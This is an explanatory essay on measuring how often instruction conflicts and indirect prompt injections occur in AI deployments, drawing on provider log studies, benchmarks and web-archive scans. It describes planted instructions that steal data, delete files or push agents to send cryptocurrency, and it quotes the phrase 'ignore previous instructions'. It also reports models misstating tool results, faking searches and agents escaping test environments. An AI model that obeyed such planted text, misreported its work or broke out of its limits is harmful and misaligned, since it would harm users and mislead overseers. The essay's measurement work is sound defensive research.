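# Why the real-world base rate of instruction conflicts in AI deployments is hard to measure

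## What an instruction conflict is and what its base rate would tell us

Chatbots and AI agents run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Agents can also act, for instance by searching the web, editing files or sending email. The instructions that steer these systems are also text, and they come from several sources whose authors may know nothing of one another. An instruction conflict occurs when two instructions apply to an AI system and it cannot fully follow both. The base rate of such conflicts is how often they occur in ordinary use, as a share of a stated unit such as messages or conversations.

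Nobody has published a sound figure for the base rate of instruction conflicts, though researchers write as if it were high. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls conflicting requirements "a common occurrence in complex prompts", and *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) says the instructions an agent receives "often disagree", but neither remark comes with a number.

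An online shoe shop's support assistant might receive instructions from four sources. The provider is the company that trained and serves the model, such as OpenAI, and it has its own rules, such as a ban on helping with fraud. The operator is the shop, which built the assistant on the provider's model (OpenAI's documents use the word "developer"). The shop has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, which includes the line "never offer refunds." The user is a customer whose boots split after a week and who demands the money back. To check the manufacturer's warranty, the assistant opens a web page. The page's text is a tool output, the general name for whatever a search, a file, a program or another agent returns to the model. Somebody has planted a line in that page telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and email the customer's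 order history to a given address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, meaning an instruction planted in content the system reads in order to redirect the system from the user's task.

Only one of the two conflicts here is an attack, because the customer is not trying to subvert anything. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, points out that users may not know that an operator's instructions exist, and operators may not know what OpenAI has added above theirs. So the customer can cause a conflict without ever learning of it.

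Instructions from a single source can conflict. One of He and colleagues' test prompts includes an instruction to write an email of exactly five sentences and, further down, another to write at least ten.

### How OpenAI ranks the sources

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of instruction sources that determines which one the model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the company's ranking as "System > developer > user > tool". Here "system" means messages from OpenAI itself, so the shop's system prompt counts as a developer message, one level below.

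The Model Spec places a "root" level above the system level, for rules that no message can override. When two instructions come from the same level, the later one overrides the earlier one. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, but the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged that the chain of command "remains fundamentally unchanged".

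The OpenAI researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go down the ranking one role at a time. Each role's instructions pick out a set Cᵢ of acceptable replies. If some replies are still available that also lie in Cᵢ, keep only those; if none are, ignore the instruction and move on:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

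In the shop, OpenAI's rules exclude some replies, and the shop's line excludes every reply that offers a refund. The customer demands a reply that offers one. No reply can satisfy all three, so the customer's demand does not apply. If the customer had also asked for an answer in Spanish, that request would still apply, because many of the remaining replies can be in Spanish. The planted line is ruled out for the same reason as the refund demand, provided the rules above it protect customer data.

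The procedure and the Model Spec treat harmless tool text differently. Suppose the warranty page had said only "End your reply with our slogan." The procedure allows this instruction because it is compatible with every higher-priority one. The Model Spec gives tool outputs no authority unless a higher-priority instruction grants them some, so the model should ignore the request for a slogan. Whether to count such a request as a conflict is a small part of a larger dispute over how to define one.

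### Conflicts made to order

OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking using artificial conflicts. Each task in IH-Challenge, the training dataset it released in March 2026, has a high-priority instruction (for example, answer only "Yes" or "No"), a blank for a lower-priority message, and a short program that grades the reply. During training, a second model, the attacker, writes a message to fill the blank, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the grade, until it stops or runs out of attempts. This process selects messages that are hard for the model to resist. Guo and colleagues also included tasks with no real conflict, such as one where the high-priority message includes a password and a note that it isn't confidential, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

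This is a reasonable way to train a model, but it doesn't show how often conflicts occur in real deployments, because OpenAI chose what share of IH-Challenge tasks contain one.

The same goes for the public tests. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, has a main set that was checked to make sure it contained no conflicts, plus 32 extra cases built with exactly one conflict each. Laddha and colleagues wrote 1,080 scenarios and put incompatible instructions into every one. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) recommends that training conflicts be "diverse and strong", which makes sense for training, but a survey needs a representative sample. In discussing training, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that real use has a long tail of contexts and edge cases that "only show up at scale".

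### Present, noticed, mishandled

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse three quantities: how often a conflict is present, how often the model detects it, and how often the model handles it wrongly. In the shop, the ban on refunds and the demand for one conflict whatever the assistant does. The assistant would handle the conflict wrongly if it promised the refund or emailed the order history.

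Experiments suggest that searching old conversations for replies in which the model remarks that its instructions clash would miss most conflicts. He et al. inserted contradictions into users' own requests and looked at what models did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user most often of the models they tested, in 45% of cases. GPT-4o simply wrote an answer in 97.5% of cases when the request held one or two contradictions. Laddha et al. set instructions from different sources against each other in 14 open-weight models. They found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict. Their keyword search will have missed some phrasings, and newer or larger models may mention conflicts more often.

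Some replies that don't mention the conflict handle it correctly, and others don't. If the shop's assistant politely declines the refund without mentioning its system prompt, it has followed the instruction hierarchy.

A model can also recognise a conflict when asked about it and still resolve it wrongly. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-IT a system prompt that said to answer only in English, and later asked it for an answer in French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one ordinary exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, the same model was almost always right.

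Kariyappa and Suh use the model's written reasoning to sort failures into three types. The reasoning may leave out or misstate the instruction that should have taken priority, it may include that instruction but draw the wrong conclusion about which one takes priority, or it may be correct while the reply still breaks the rule. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then agreed to turn its instructions into pseudocode and included the secret code in the result.

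The standard tests measure the last of the three quantities, mishandling, as a conditional failure rate, which is how often a model handles a conflict wrongly when one is present. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Mini mishandled 17% of developer–user test conflicts before training on IH-Challenge and 5% after. The test conversations came from people OpenAI had asked to try to break earlier models, so they are probably harder than those a shoe shop would get in a week.

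Even a conditional rate depends on whether it is calculated per task or per attempt. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini, with a bounty for success. The attackers beat the model on 36.2% of tasks but in only 1.5% of attempts, because they averaged about 33 attempts per task. Both figures are correct, but either one alone would give readers quite a different impression of the model.

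### What the missing number is for

A conditional failure rate says nothing about how many failures happen in the world. For that one needs a multiplication:

failures = uses × conflict rate × conditional failure rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a system a billion times a day and that it mishandles 10% of the instruction conflicts it meets. If one use in 1,000 contains a conflict, there are a million conflicts and 100,000 failures a day. If one use in a million contains a conflict, there are 1,000 conflicts and 100 failures a day. The model and its benchmark score are the same in both cases. The number of failures differs by a factor of 1,000 only because the base rate does, and nobody knows what the real base rate is.

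That difference would affect decisions about safeguards. In one safeguard that Kariyappa and Suh tested, the model drafts a reply, checks it against its higher-priority instructions, and rewrites it if it breaks them. The check adds a step to every query, including the great majority (presumably) without a conflict. In the invented example, a provider would run 10,000 checks for each failure it could prevent at the higher conflict rate, and ten million at the lower one. Even ten million checks might be worthwhile if the failure were bad enough, such as a leak of medical records, but a provider could hardly judge that without some idea of the conflict rate.

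The last term of the multiplication has to be the failure rate on conflicts as they arise in use, which depends on the mix of conflicts because models fail more often on some kinds than others. OpenAI's retrained model failed on 5% of the developer–user conflicts in its tests but on 14% of the system–developer ones. If 90% of conflicts were developer–user and 10% were system–developer, these scores would give an overall failure rate of 5.9%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 13.1%. The multiplication therefore requires the mix of conflicts as well as their number, and staged tests supply neither.

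People can't read a billion conversations a day, so any large count needs a detector, a program (often another language model) that flags conversations that seem to contain a conflict. A detector's sensitivity is the share of conversations with a conflict that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of conversations without a conflict that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged conversations that do contain a conflict.

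Precision depends on how common real conflicts are. In tests by He and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 87.3% at detecting conflicts on F1, which combines precision with sensitivity, but about half of the requests in each test set contained a conflict. The same detector would have much lower precision on traffic where conflicts are rare, since even a small false positive rate can then produce more false alarms than correct detections.

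There are three views on how to measure the base rate. Some people think providers should count conflicts in their own logs, which contain the instructions from every source. Others think outsiders can estimate the rate from public evidence, such as published system prompts, conversations shared by users, and web pages with planted instructions. A third group would replace the single rate with conditional rates, which measure how often a particular kind of conflict arises in a particular kind of product, per message, per tool call or per user, and how often the model then gets it wrong.

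## The case for counting conflicts in the providers' own logs

A conflict is a relation between two pieces of text, so nobody can see it by reading only one of them. In the shoe shop, the demand for a refund looks like any other complaint unless you also read the operator's instruction forbidding refunds. Laddha and colleagues built a test in which five sources (the operator's policy, the project's configuration, the user, a saved note and a tool output) each named a different way to run the same retraining job. Each instruction was sensible by itself.

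In ordinary use, conflicting instructions end up together at the provider. A language model normally keeps no memory between requests, so each time an agent takes a step, the operator's software sends the provider the system prompt, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. The provider adds its own rules and runs the model on all of it. If the provider logs the request, the log contains both sides of the conflict and the model's reply.

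A study of the logs could therefore supply all the figures that must be multiplied to calculate the total number of failures in the world. The provider already knows the number of uses. A classifier run on a random sample of them could record whether each contains a conflict, which sources conflict, and how the model responded. A random sample would also include the dull, harmless conflicts that no one would bother to report.

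Counting has also become easier, because providers now have their own models read the conversations. A person reading one a minute would need about eight working years to get through a million. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated tool to sort a random sample of a million conversations, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Anthropic has also searched about 1.5 million interactions for signs such as users treating Claude as a definitive authority, and analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from some 235,000 people. Instruction conflict is arguably no vaguer a category than personal guidance.

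The sample need not even be that large. If a share p of conversations contains a conflict, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that an event with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. Under the two invented conflict rates from earlier, a sample of that size would contain about 100 conflicts if the rate were one in 1,000, and most likely none if it were one in a million. A provider could therefore distinguish the two rates with a tenth of the conversations in Anthropic's guidance study, provided that the classifier makes few mistakes (a demanding condition when conflicts are rare).

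### Who can see what

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its own rules, the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool outputs that reach the model | What the operator's software does before and after each request; other providers' traffic |
| Operator | Its own system prompt, its users' messages, the tool outputs its software fetches | Some of the provider's rules; everyone else's products |
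| User | Their own messages and the replies | Usually the system prompt, and often the tool outputs |
| Outside researcher | Published prompts, shared conversations, their own experiments | Nearly all private traffic |
| Regulator | What it demands and receives | Whatever it hasn't asked for |
| Anyone running a downloaded model | All the text on their own machine | All the text on everyone else's |

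The operator seems a good second choice because it wrote the system prompt and holds its users' messages. But its ordinary software logs would miss conflicts, because they record errors and a conflict doesn't cause one. The engineering blog TianPan.co (2026) describes a system prompt that four engineers on two teams changed eleven times. Each change made sense, but together they produced a "contradiction machine". Nothing crashed, but the model behaved slightly differently from one situation to the next, in ways that were hard to reproduce. Another post on the blog describes platforms that combine their own instructions with those of each business customer. When the two conflict, the model often follows whichever is more recent or more specific, and the platform's owner gets no log entry. Both posts give a practitioner's observations, without counts. An operator could measure a conflict rate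 by running a classifier over its own traffic, but the rate would cover only one product.

Outside researchers mostly build conflicts by hand. For example, the annotators for *OctoBench* wrote conflicts that each involved two of three sources: the system prompt, the user's request and the project's documentation.

In a pilot described by Anthropic, three outside groups ran their own research questions on Claude.ai or Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, with roughly 250,000 conversations for each group. The groups were a language technology lab at Stanford, a human information processing lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The researchers never saw a conversation. Under the terms that Anthropic published, the tool they used returned descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each group. An outside group could presumably use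 the same tool to study instruction conflicts. However, Claude.ai and Claude Code are Anthropic's own products, so the results would leave out conflicts like the shoe shop's, where an outside business wrote the system prompt.

Providers cannot log all AI traffic. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The Qwen models that Laddha and colleagues tested are an example. If a hospital runs one on its own servers, the company that trained it receives no data, and the only logs are those the hospital decides to keep. A firm that rents out the same model from its own data centre has logs, but only for its own customers. So even if every provider cooperated fully, their logs would give a conflict rate for centrally hosted models, not for all AI use.

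### Anthropic's million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to counting conflicts in providers' own logs. It used two sets of data to examine how independently agents work and how risky their actions are.

One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, the interface through which operators' software sends requests to Claude. A tool call is a request by the model to run a tool, such as opening a page or executing a command. Claude read each call with its system prompt and conversation history, then estimated, among other things, how risky the action was and how independently the agent was acting, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool, to group similar actions, and averaged the scores.

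The other set came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a session (one continuous piece of work) from start to finish. One analysis covered 500,000 sessions. Another covered 500,000 times a person interrupted Claude and 500,000 completed turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the API calls. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved. About 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users let Claude act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for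 new users. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

Nothing in these results is a conflict rate. The nearest things to one are in Anthropic's breakdown of why work stopped:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
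| To run diagnostics or see how tests came out | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was overdoing things | 17% |
| To ask what a vague or incomplete request meant | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To have an action approved first | 11% | To change what they were asking for partway through | 5% |

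The 13% is the share of Claude's stops that involved vague requests, so it doesn't measure how often instructions conflict. "Make the page look better" is vague but contradicts nothing. Because the 13% is a share of stops and not of all Claude's work, it would also stay the same if Claude stopped ten times as often for the same mix of reasons. A conflict can cause a stop only if Claude notices it and decides to ask. In He and colleagues' experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised planted contradictions with the user less than half the time. Even when Claude does ask, it may offer two ways forward, which would put the conflict in the 35% row.

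The 5% figure is closer to a measure of conflicts, because a new requirement often contradicts an old one. Usually, though, a person who interrupts to say "use Python after all" has withdrawn the earlier instruction, so only one of the two still applies. The figure is also a share of interruptions rather than turns, but the study gives enough data to convert it. If people interrupt between 5% and 9% of turns, and 5% of interruptions change the requirements, then such changes interrupt 0.25% to 0.45% of turns, or between one in 400 and one in 220. This assumes that newcomers and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons. The rate comes from real logs, but it leaves out everyone who waited for Claude to finish before changing their mind, and it can't capture conflicts between a user and an operator or a web page.

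The API sample is the more promising of the two for counting those clashes. Claude's input included the system prompt and the history for all 998,481 calls, so adding a question about conflicts would have required no access to additional data.

Several of the limits Anthropic acknowledges in the study would also apply to a count of conflicts. All the traffic is Anthropic's, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently. The data is from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents are changing fast. On the API, Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into sessions, and counting tool calls gives more weight to products that make many of them. Claude Code provides whole sessions, but it is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking them by reading the underlying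 data. When the researchers checked against internal data, they found that Claude's labels sometimes indicated a human in the loop when there was none.

Anthropic also sees little of what operators build around the model. A tool call that seems to run unsupervised may go to a human reviewer before anything happens. The shoe shop's software might delete planted instructions from a web page before the page reaches Claude, in which case Anthropic would miss the conflict. Or the software might block a refund that Claude had promised, and Anthropic would record a failure that did the shop no harm.

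Anthropic can't tell evaluations from real work, which is the most important limit for measuring conflicts. It suspects that several of its riskiest groups of actions, including one about stealing access keys through hidden backdoors, are largely security tests. People who test AI systems write conflicts on purpose, and many of them use the same API as everyone else. If one real request in 1,000 contained a conflict, and 1% of all traffic were test requests that all contained one, staged conflicts would outnumber real ones by ten to one and the provider would report a rate about eleven times too high.

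### OpenAI's replayed conversations

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in publishing how often its models misbehave in particular ways. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to forecast a new model's misbehaviour from conversations with an old one. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another OpenAI model labelled it. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grading to its real traffic to check the forecast.

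The work used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Nine concern things like false claims about work or tools, and most of these refine categories from a December 2025 post by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll. The other 11 include hateful or sexual content and encouraging emotional dependence. In real traffic, about 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies presented as true something the model's own reasoning indicated was false. About 207 misstated or invented tool results, and about 5 contained extremist content.

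The forecasts were decent. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

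OpenAI can evidently count events that occur a few times in 100,000 replies and is willing to publish the results, but none of its 20 categories is an instruction conflict. Conflicts should in one respect be easier to count than any of these, because a conflict is already in the conversation before the model answers. A grader could look for it in the recorded text without generating a new reply. OpenAI could then replay the conversations that contain a conflict with a new model and measure how often it fails on conflicts that arose naturally.

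The sample would have to change, however. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. They left out the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file. These exclusions remove most of the settings where an outside business writes the system prompt, and all the uploaded documents that might contain instructions. Counting conflicts in the remaining conversations would reveal a fair amount about users who contradict themselves or OpenAI's rules, but little about conflicts involving an outside business's instructions.

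A separate experiment in the same paper used data closer to the missing traffic. It drew on about 120,000 Codex trajectories (complete records of an agent's steps) from OpenAI's own employees, chosen because the company also had the state of the code at the time. To replay an agent's work without letting an unreleased model touch live systems, the experiment had another model imitate the tools. When that model could consult the original conversation, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, a judge comparing simulated runs with real ones picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The trajectories include the employee's request, the tool outputs and the project's files, including any instructions in those files. OpenAI could therefore search them for real examples of the conflicts that OctoBench's annotators had to invent, at least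 among its own staff.

OpenAI has also had models search past conversations for points where the user's mood soured, then consider whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. Since the Model Spec includes the instruction hierarchy, some of those violations may well be mishandled conflicts. But neither rate can be worked out from the ratio alone. Mood is also a doubtful guide, because the customer with the split boots will be annoyed if the assistant correctly refuses the refund and delighted if it wrongly grants it.

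Neither company has published a conflict rate from its logs, and there is no sign that any other provider has.

### What regulators can demand

If providers won't volunteer the number, a government might make them produce it. The European Commission is best placed to try. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require corrective measures. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes, and the rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

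Access to models is the less useful power here, though it sounds like the stronger one. *Article 92*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and may match what the provider's own employees have. With that much access, the Commission could stage conflicts and measure how often the model mishandles them. It still wouldn't learn how often conflicts occur in deployment, because a model's weights contain no record of the requests people send it. The rules don't mention records of users' conversations. A lawyer might argue that employee-level access, or access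 to the hosting infrastructure, includes the logs, but that would be a stretch.

A request for information seems more promising, since the Commission could ask for the rate without collecting the conversations. Its early requests came fairly close to the subject, covering cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models' use after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported requests to more than 30 companies, but these appear to be a separate set, about copyright. In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. It wants to know how many such incidents there were, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic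 après les piratages*, and it received the companies' replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

So the Commission does ask providers for counts, but none of the reported requests concerns instruction conflicts, and it isn't clear that the Commission could oblige a company to produce a statistic it has never compiled. Even if a request succeeded, others might not learn the result. The same implementing regulation bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets or other confidential information it obtains for formal proceedings, apart from giving limited access to the company under investigation. A provider could well argue that its conflict rate is a business secret. If a model runs on a hospital's own servers, its developer would have no log to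 hand over.

### Why the number is missing

Providers give reasons for restricting access to their traffic. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, write that privacy usually prevents laboratories from sharing real conversations. In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic kept the right to review their findings on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy.

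Most of these are much better reasons for withholding conversations than for withholding a percentage. One number for all of Claude's traffic would identify nobody and would give an attacker little help, although a breakdown showing which planted instructions succeed might be useful to one. Confidentiality is a stronger reason, because competitors could use a high failure rate against the provider. Still, OpenAI has published the rate at which GPT-5.4 states things its own reasoning marks as false, even though that figure was unlikely to help sales.

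Accuracy is the most serious of the four. A company that counted every mild tension between a system prompt and a user would report far more conflicts than one that counted only flat contradictions, even if their traffic were identical. Each provider has a reason to wait, because rivals could respond to the first published figure by choosing a narrower definition and reporting fewer conflicts. It is also quite possible that no provider has yet run the count.

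## The case for estimating conflicts from the public web and published prompts

Outsiders without access to a provider's logs can still read much of the text that ends up in them, because web pages are public and people have posted many operators' system prompts online. Supporters of this approach want to count the instructions in this material and use the counts to estimate how often AI systems encounter conflicting instructions.

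The best argument for using the public web and published prompts is that other people can repeat the count. When a provider publishes a rate from its logs, readers have to trust its classifier, its definition of a conflict and its choice of traffic. Anyone who distrusts a count from a public archive can rerun it with a different definition, without needing a company's permission.

Estimating conflicts from the public web can cost very little. Common Crawl is a non-profit that archives billions of web pages, which anyone can download for free. Its report *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 llms.txt files, which are short guides that websites offer to AI systems. The query that located the llms.txt files cost about $0.30. A search for classic prompt injections flagged ten files, and staff read all ten and judged four to be genuine, including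 one that told the reader it was a dog and should bark loudly. The security company Signals Corps, whose scan of web traffic Andrews (2026) describes in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, later read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts. The rates are about 7 per million files in the first count and 18 per million sites in the second, but with so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference.

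Public data is also relevant to models whose use no provider records, such as one running on a hospital's own servers, because the hospital's agent opens the same public web pages as other agents.

### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the most useful count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They took about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, containing 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is a named web server, such as shop.example.com, and can hold one page or millions.) They assigned the archive's files in rotation to 50 parallel programs and stopped each program at 25 million addresses, so a page's content did not affect whether it was included.

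They then listed phrases typical of planted instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions". They took the first phrases from research papers and reports of attacks, then swapped in synonyms for the verbs and nouns to expand the list to 3,963. Using the Aho–Corasick algorithm, they searched for all the phrases in a single pass over each page and found 27,860 matches.

Many of the matches weren't instructions, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, which a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display, because such a phrase is very unlikely to be there by accident. Two reviewers grouped the other matches by phrase and surroundings, threw out the recurring harmless types, and checked the remainder individually. They confirmed a match if the text worked as an instruction to an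 AI system rather than only describing one. That left 12,075 confirmed injections, 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

The rates follow by division:

9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 per million pages

285 ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 per million hosts

The two figures look alike but measure different things, since an affected host has 34 affected pages on average.

The paper's abstract gives a larger total, about 15,300 injections, in the same sentence as the 1.2 billion addresses. It would be a mistake to divide one by the other, because the extra cases came from somewhere else:

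| Source | How the pages got in | Matches | Confirmed | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Whatever the archive contained | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | Search for the phrases | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | Search for the phrases | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |

Censys and Shodan are search engines for machines connected to the internet. A search for a phrase returns only the pages that contain it, so adding the results to the Common Crawl count would add matches without adding the pages that didn't match, and overstate prevalence. The error would be modest for pages, about 10 per million instead of 8. But the three sources together cover 2,042 hosts (some appear in more than one), which would give 82 hosts per million, seven times the proper figure. Khodayari and colleagues avoid this error by using Common Crawl alone to estimate prevalence.

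They describe their result as a lower bound, and the true number is probably much higher. The search phrases are mostly blunt and in English, so the search would miss a politely worded instruction in Portuguese. It would also miss instructions inside images. Common Crawl doesn't archive pages behind a login, and a site can show one page to AI agents and another to everyone else. In a scan of 217 million web responses from September 2026, Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot. A server that classifies visitors this way can also show planted instructions only to AI bots.

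Web archives also let researchers look backwards, whereas a company may delete its logs. Khodayari and colleagues took the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and checked older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already had an injection, and of those with a copy from a year earlier, 66% did. This shows that many injections stay up for a long time. It doesn't show that injections became more common, because the comparison leaves out every page whose owner had removed one before October 2025.

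### Google's scan and what it counted

Google published a similar scan in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered it along with a report from the security company Forcepoint. Forcepoint had found a page containing a complete PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments.

Google also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages, and filtered the pages in three stages. It first searched for well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI", to find candidate pages. Its Gemini model then classified the intent of the suspicious text and checked whether it fit the page's subject. Finally, people reviewed the remaining pages.

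The second stage was necessary because most of the first stage's matches were harmless. Research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection quote examples of it, and they far outnumbered real attempts. Common Crawl's staff had the same trouble with llms.txt files, where three of the six false alarms came from technical writing about how language models work.

Many of the real attempts were pranks, such as an invisible line telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some to delete the files on a user's machine. These were mostly crude, and Google thought they were experiments or pranks.

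The malicious category in Google's scan grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute count for any category. The growth could mean a rise from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Although the data is public, outsiders can't verify Google's count, convert it into a rate per million pages, or check it against Khodayari and colleagues' figure.

Google's category of helpful guidance raises the problem of definition again, and Common Crawl's analysis gives an idea of how much the definition matters. Besides four genuine injections, its llms.txt search flagged 3,793 files with mild steering, such as "focus on these pages", and 102 with promotional instructions, such as one to always recommend the company's product. Counting all of these would raise the rate from 7 per million files to nearly 7,000. Most of the mild steering would never conflict with what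 a user wanted, but an instruction to recommend the company's product would if the user had asked for an impartial comparison.

The mix of planted instructions is also uncertain. Of the 15,387 in Khodayari and colleagues' full collection, about 8,900 were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them print nonsense, and about 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material. About 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling an AI that fills in job applications to include a particular phrase. Some had more than one purpose. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or data, as the line on the shoe shop's warranty page is.

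Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a rather different mix of injections. In its records, 14.2% aimed to destroy data, while such commands made up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. Unit 42 classed 37.8% as visible plain text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of theirs as visible on the page. Unit 42's data came from its own monitoring, which presumably leans towards sites its customers need protection from. It doesn't say how many pages it examined, so its percentages describe only the attacks it found and can't be turned into a rate.

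### From planted to encountered

Eight per million is the share of archived pages with a planted instruction. The base rate concerns how often AI systems run into one. Suppose an agent opens 50 pages in a session and picks them at random from the archive. The chance that at least one has a planted instruction is

1 − (1 − 0.000008)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0004,

or about one session in 2,500. If people ran ten million such sessions a day, about 4,000 of them would include a planted instruction.

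But agents don't pick pages at random; they follow search results and links, which lead mostly to well-known sites. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher ones beyond the top 100,000, so an agent that stays on popular sites should meet injections on fewer than one in 2,500 pages. Rates also varied by subject. They were higher for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services, even among some popular sites, and low for banking and air travel.

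Attackers can also make agents more likely to encounter their pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency, and that the sites' creators had tried to raise their search rankings. A planted page at the top of the results for a common question could reach more agents than many rarely visited pages combined, but a count of pages would include it only once.

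Clustering makes the rate even harder to estimate. The affected pages sit on very few hosts, and one template, an instruction to write a story about some topic, accounts for 1,463 pages on just two of them. Only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts have any injections, so if an agent chose one host at random and read 50 pages there, at most one session in 87,000 would include an injection. That is about 35 times lower than the estimate from the same data for an agent that chooses 50 separate pages. The rare agent that landed on an affected host might encounter dozens of injections in a row.

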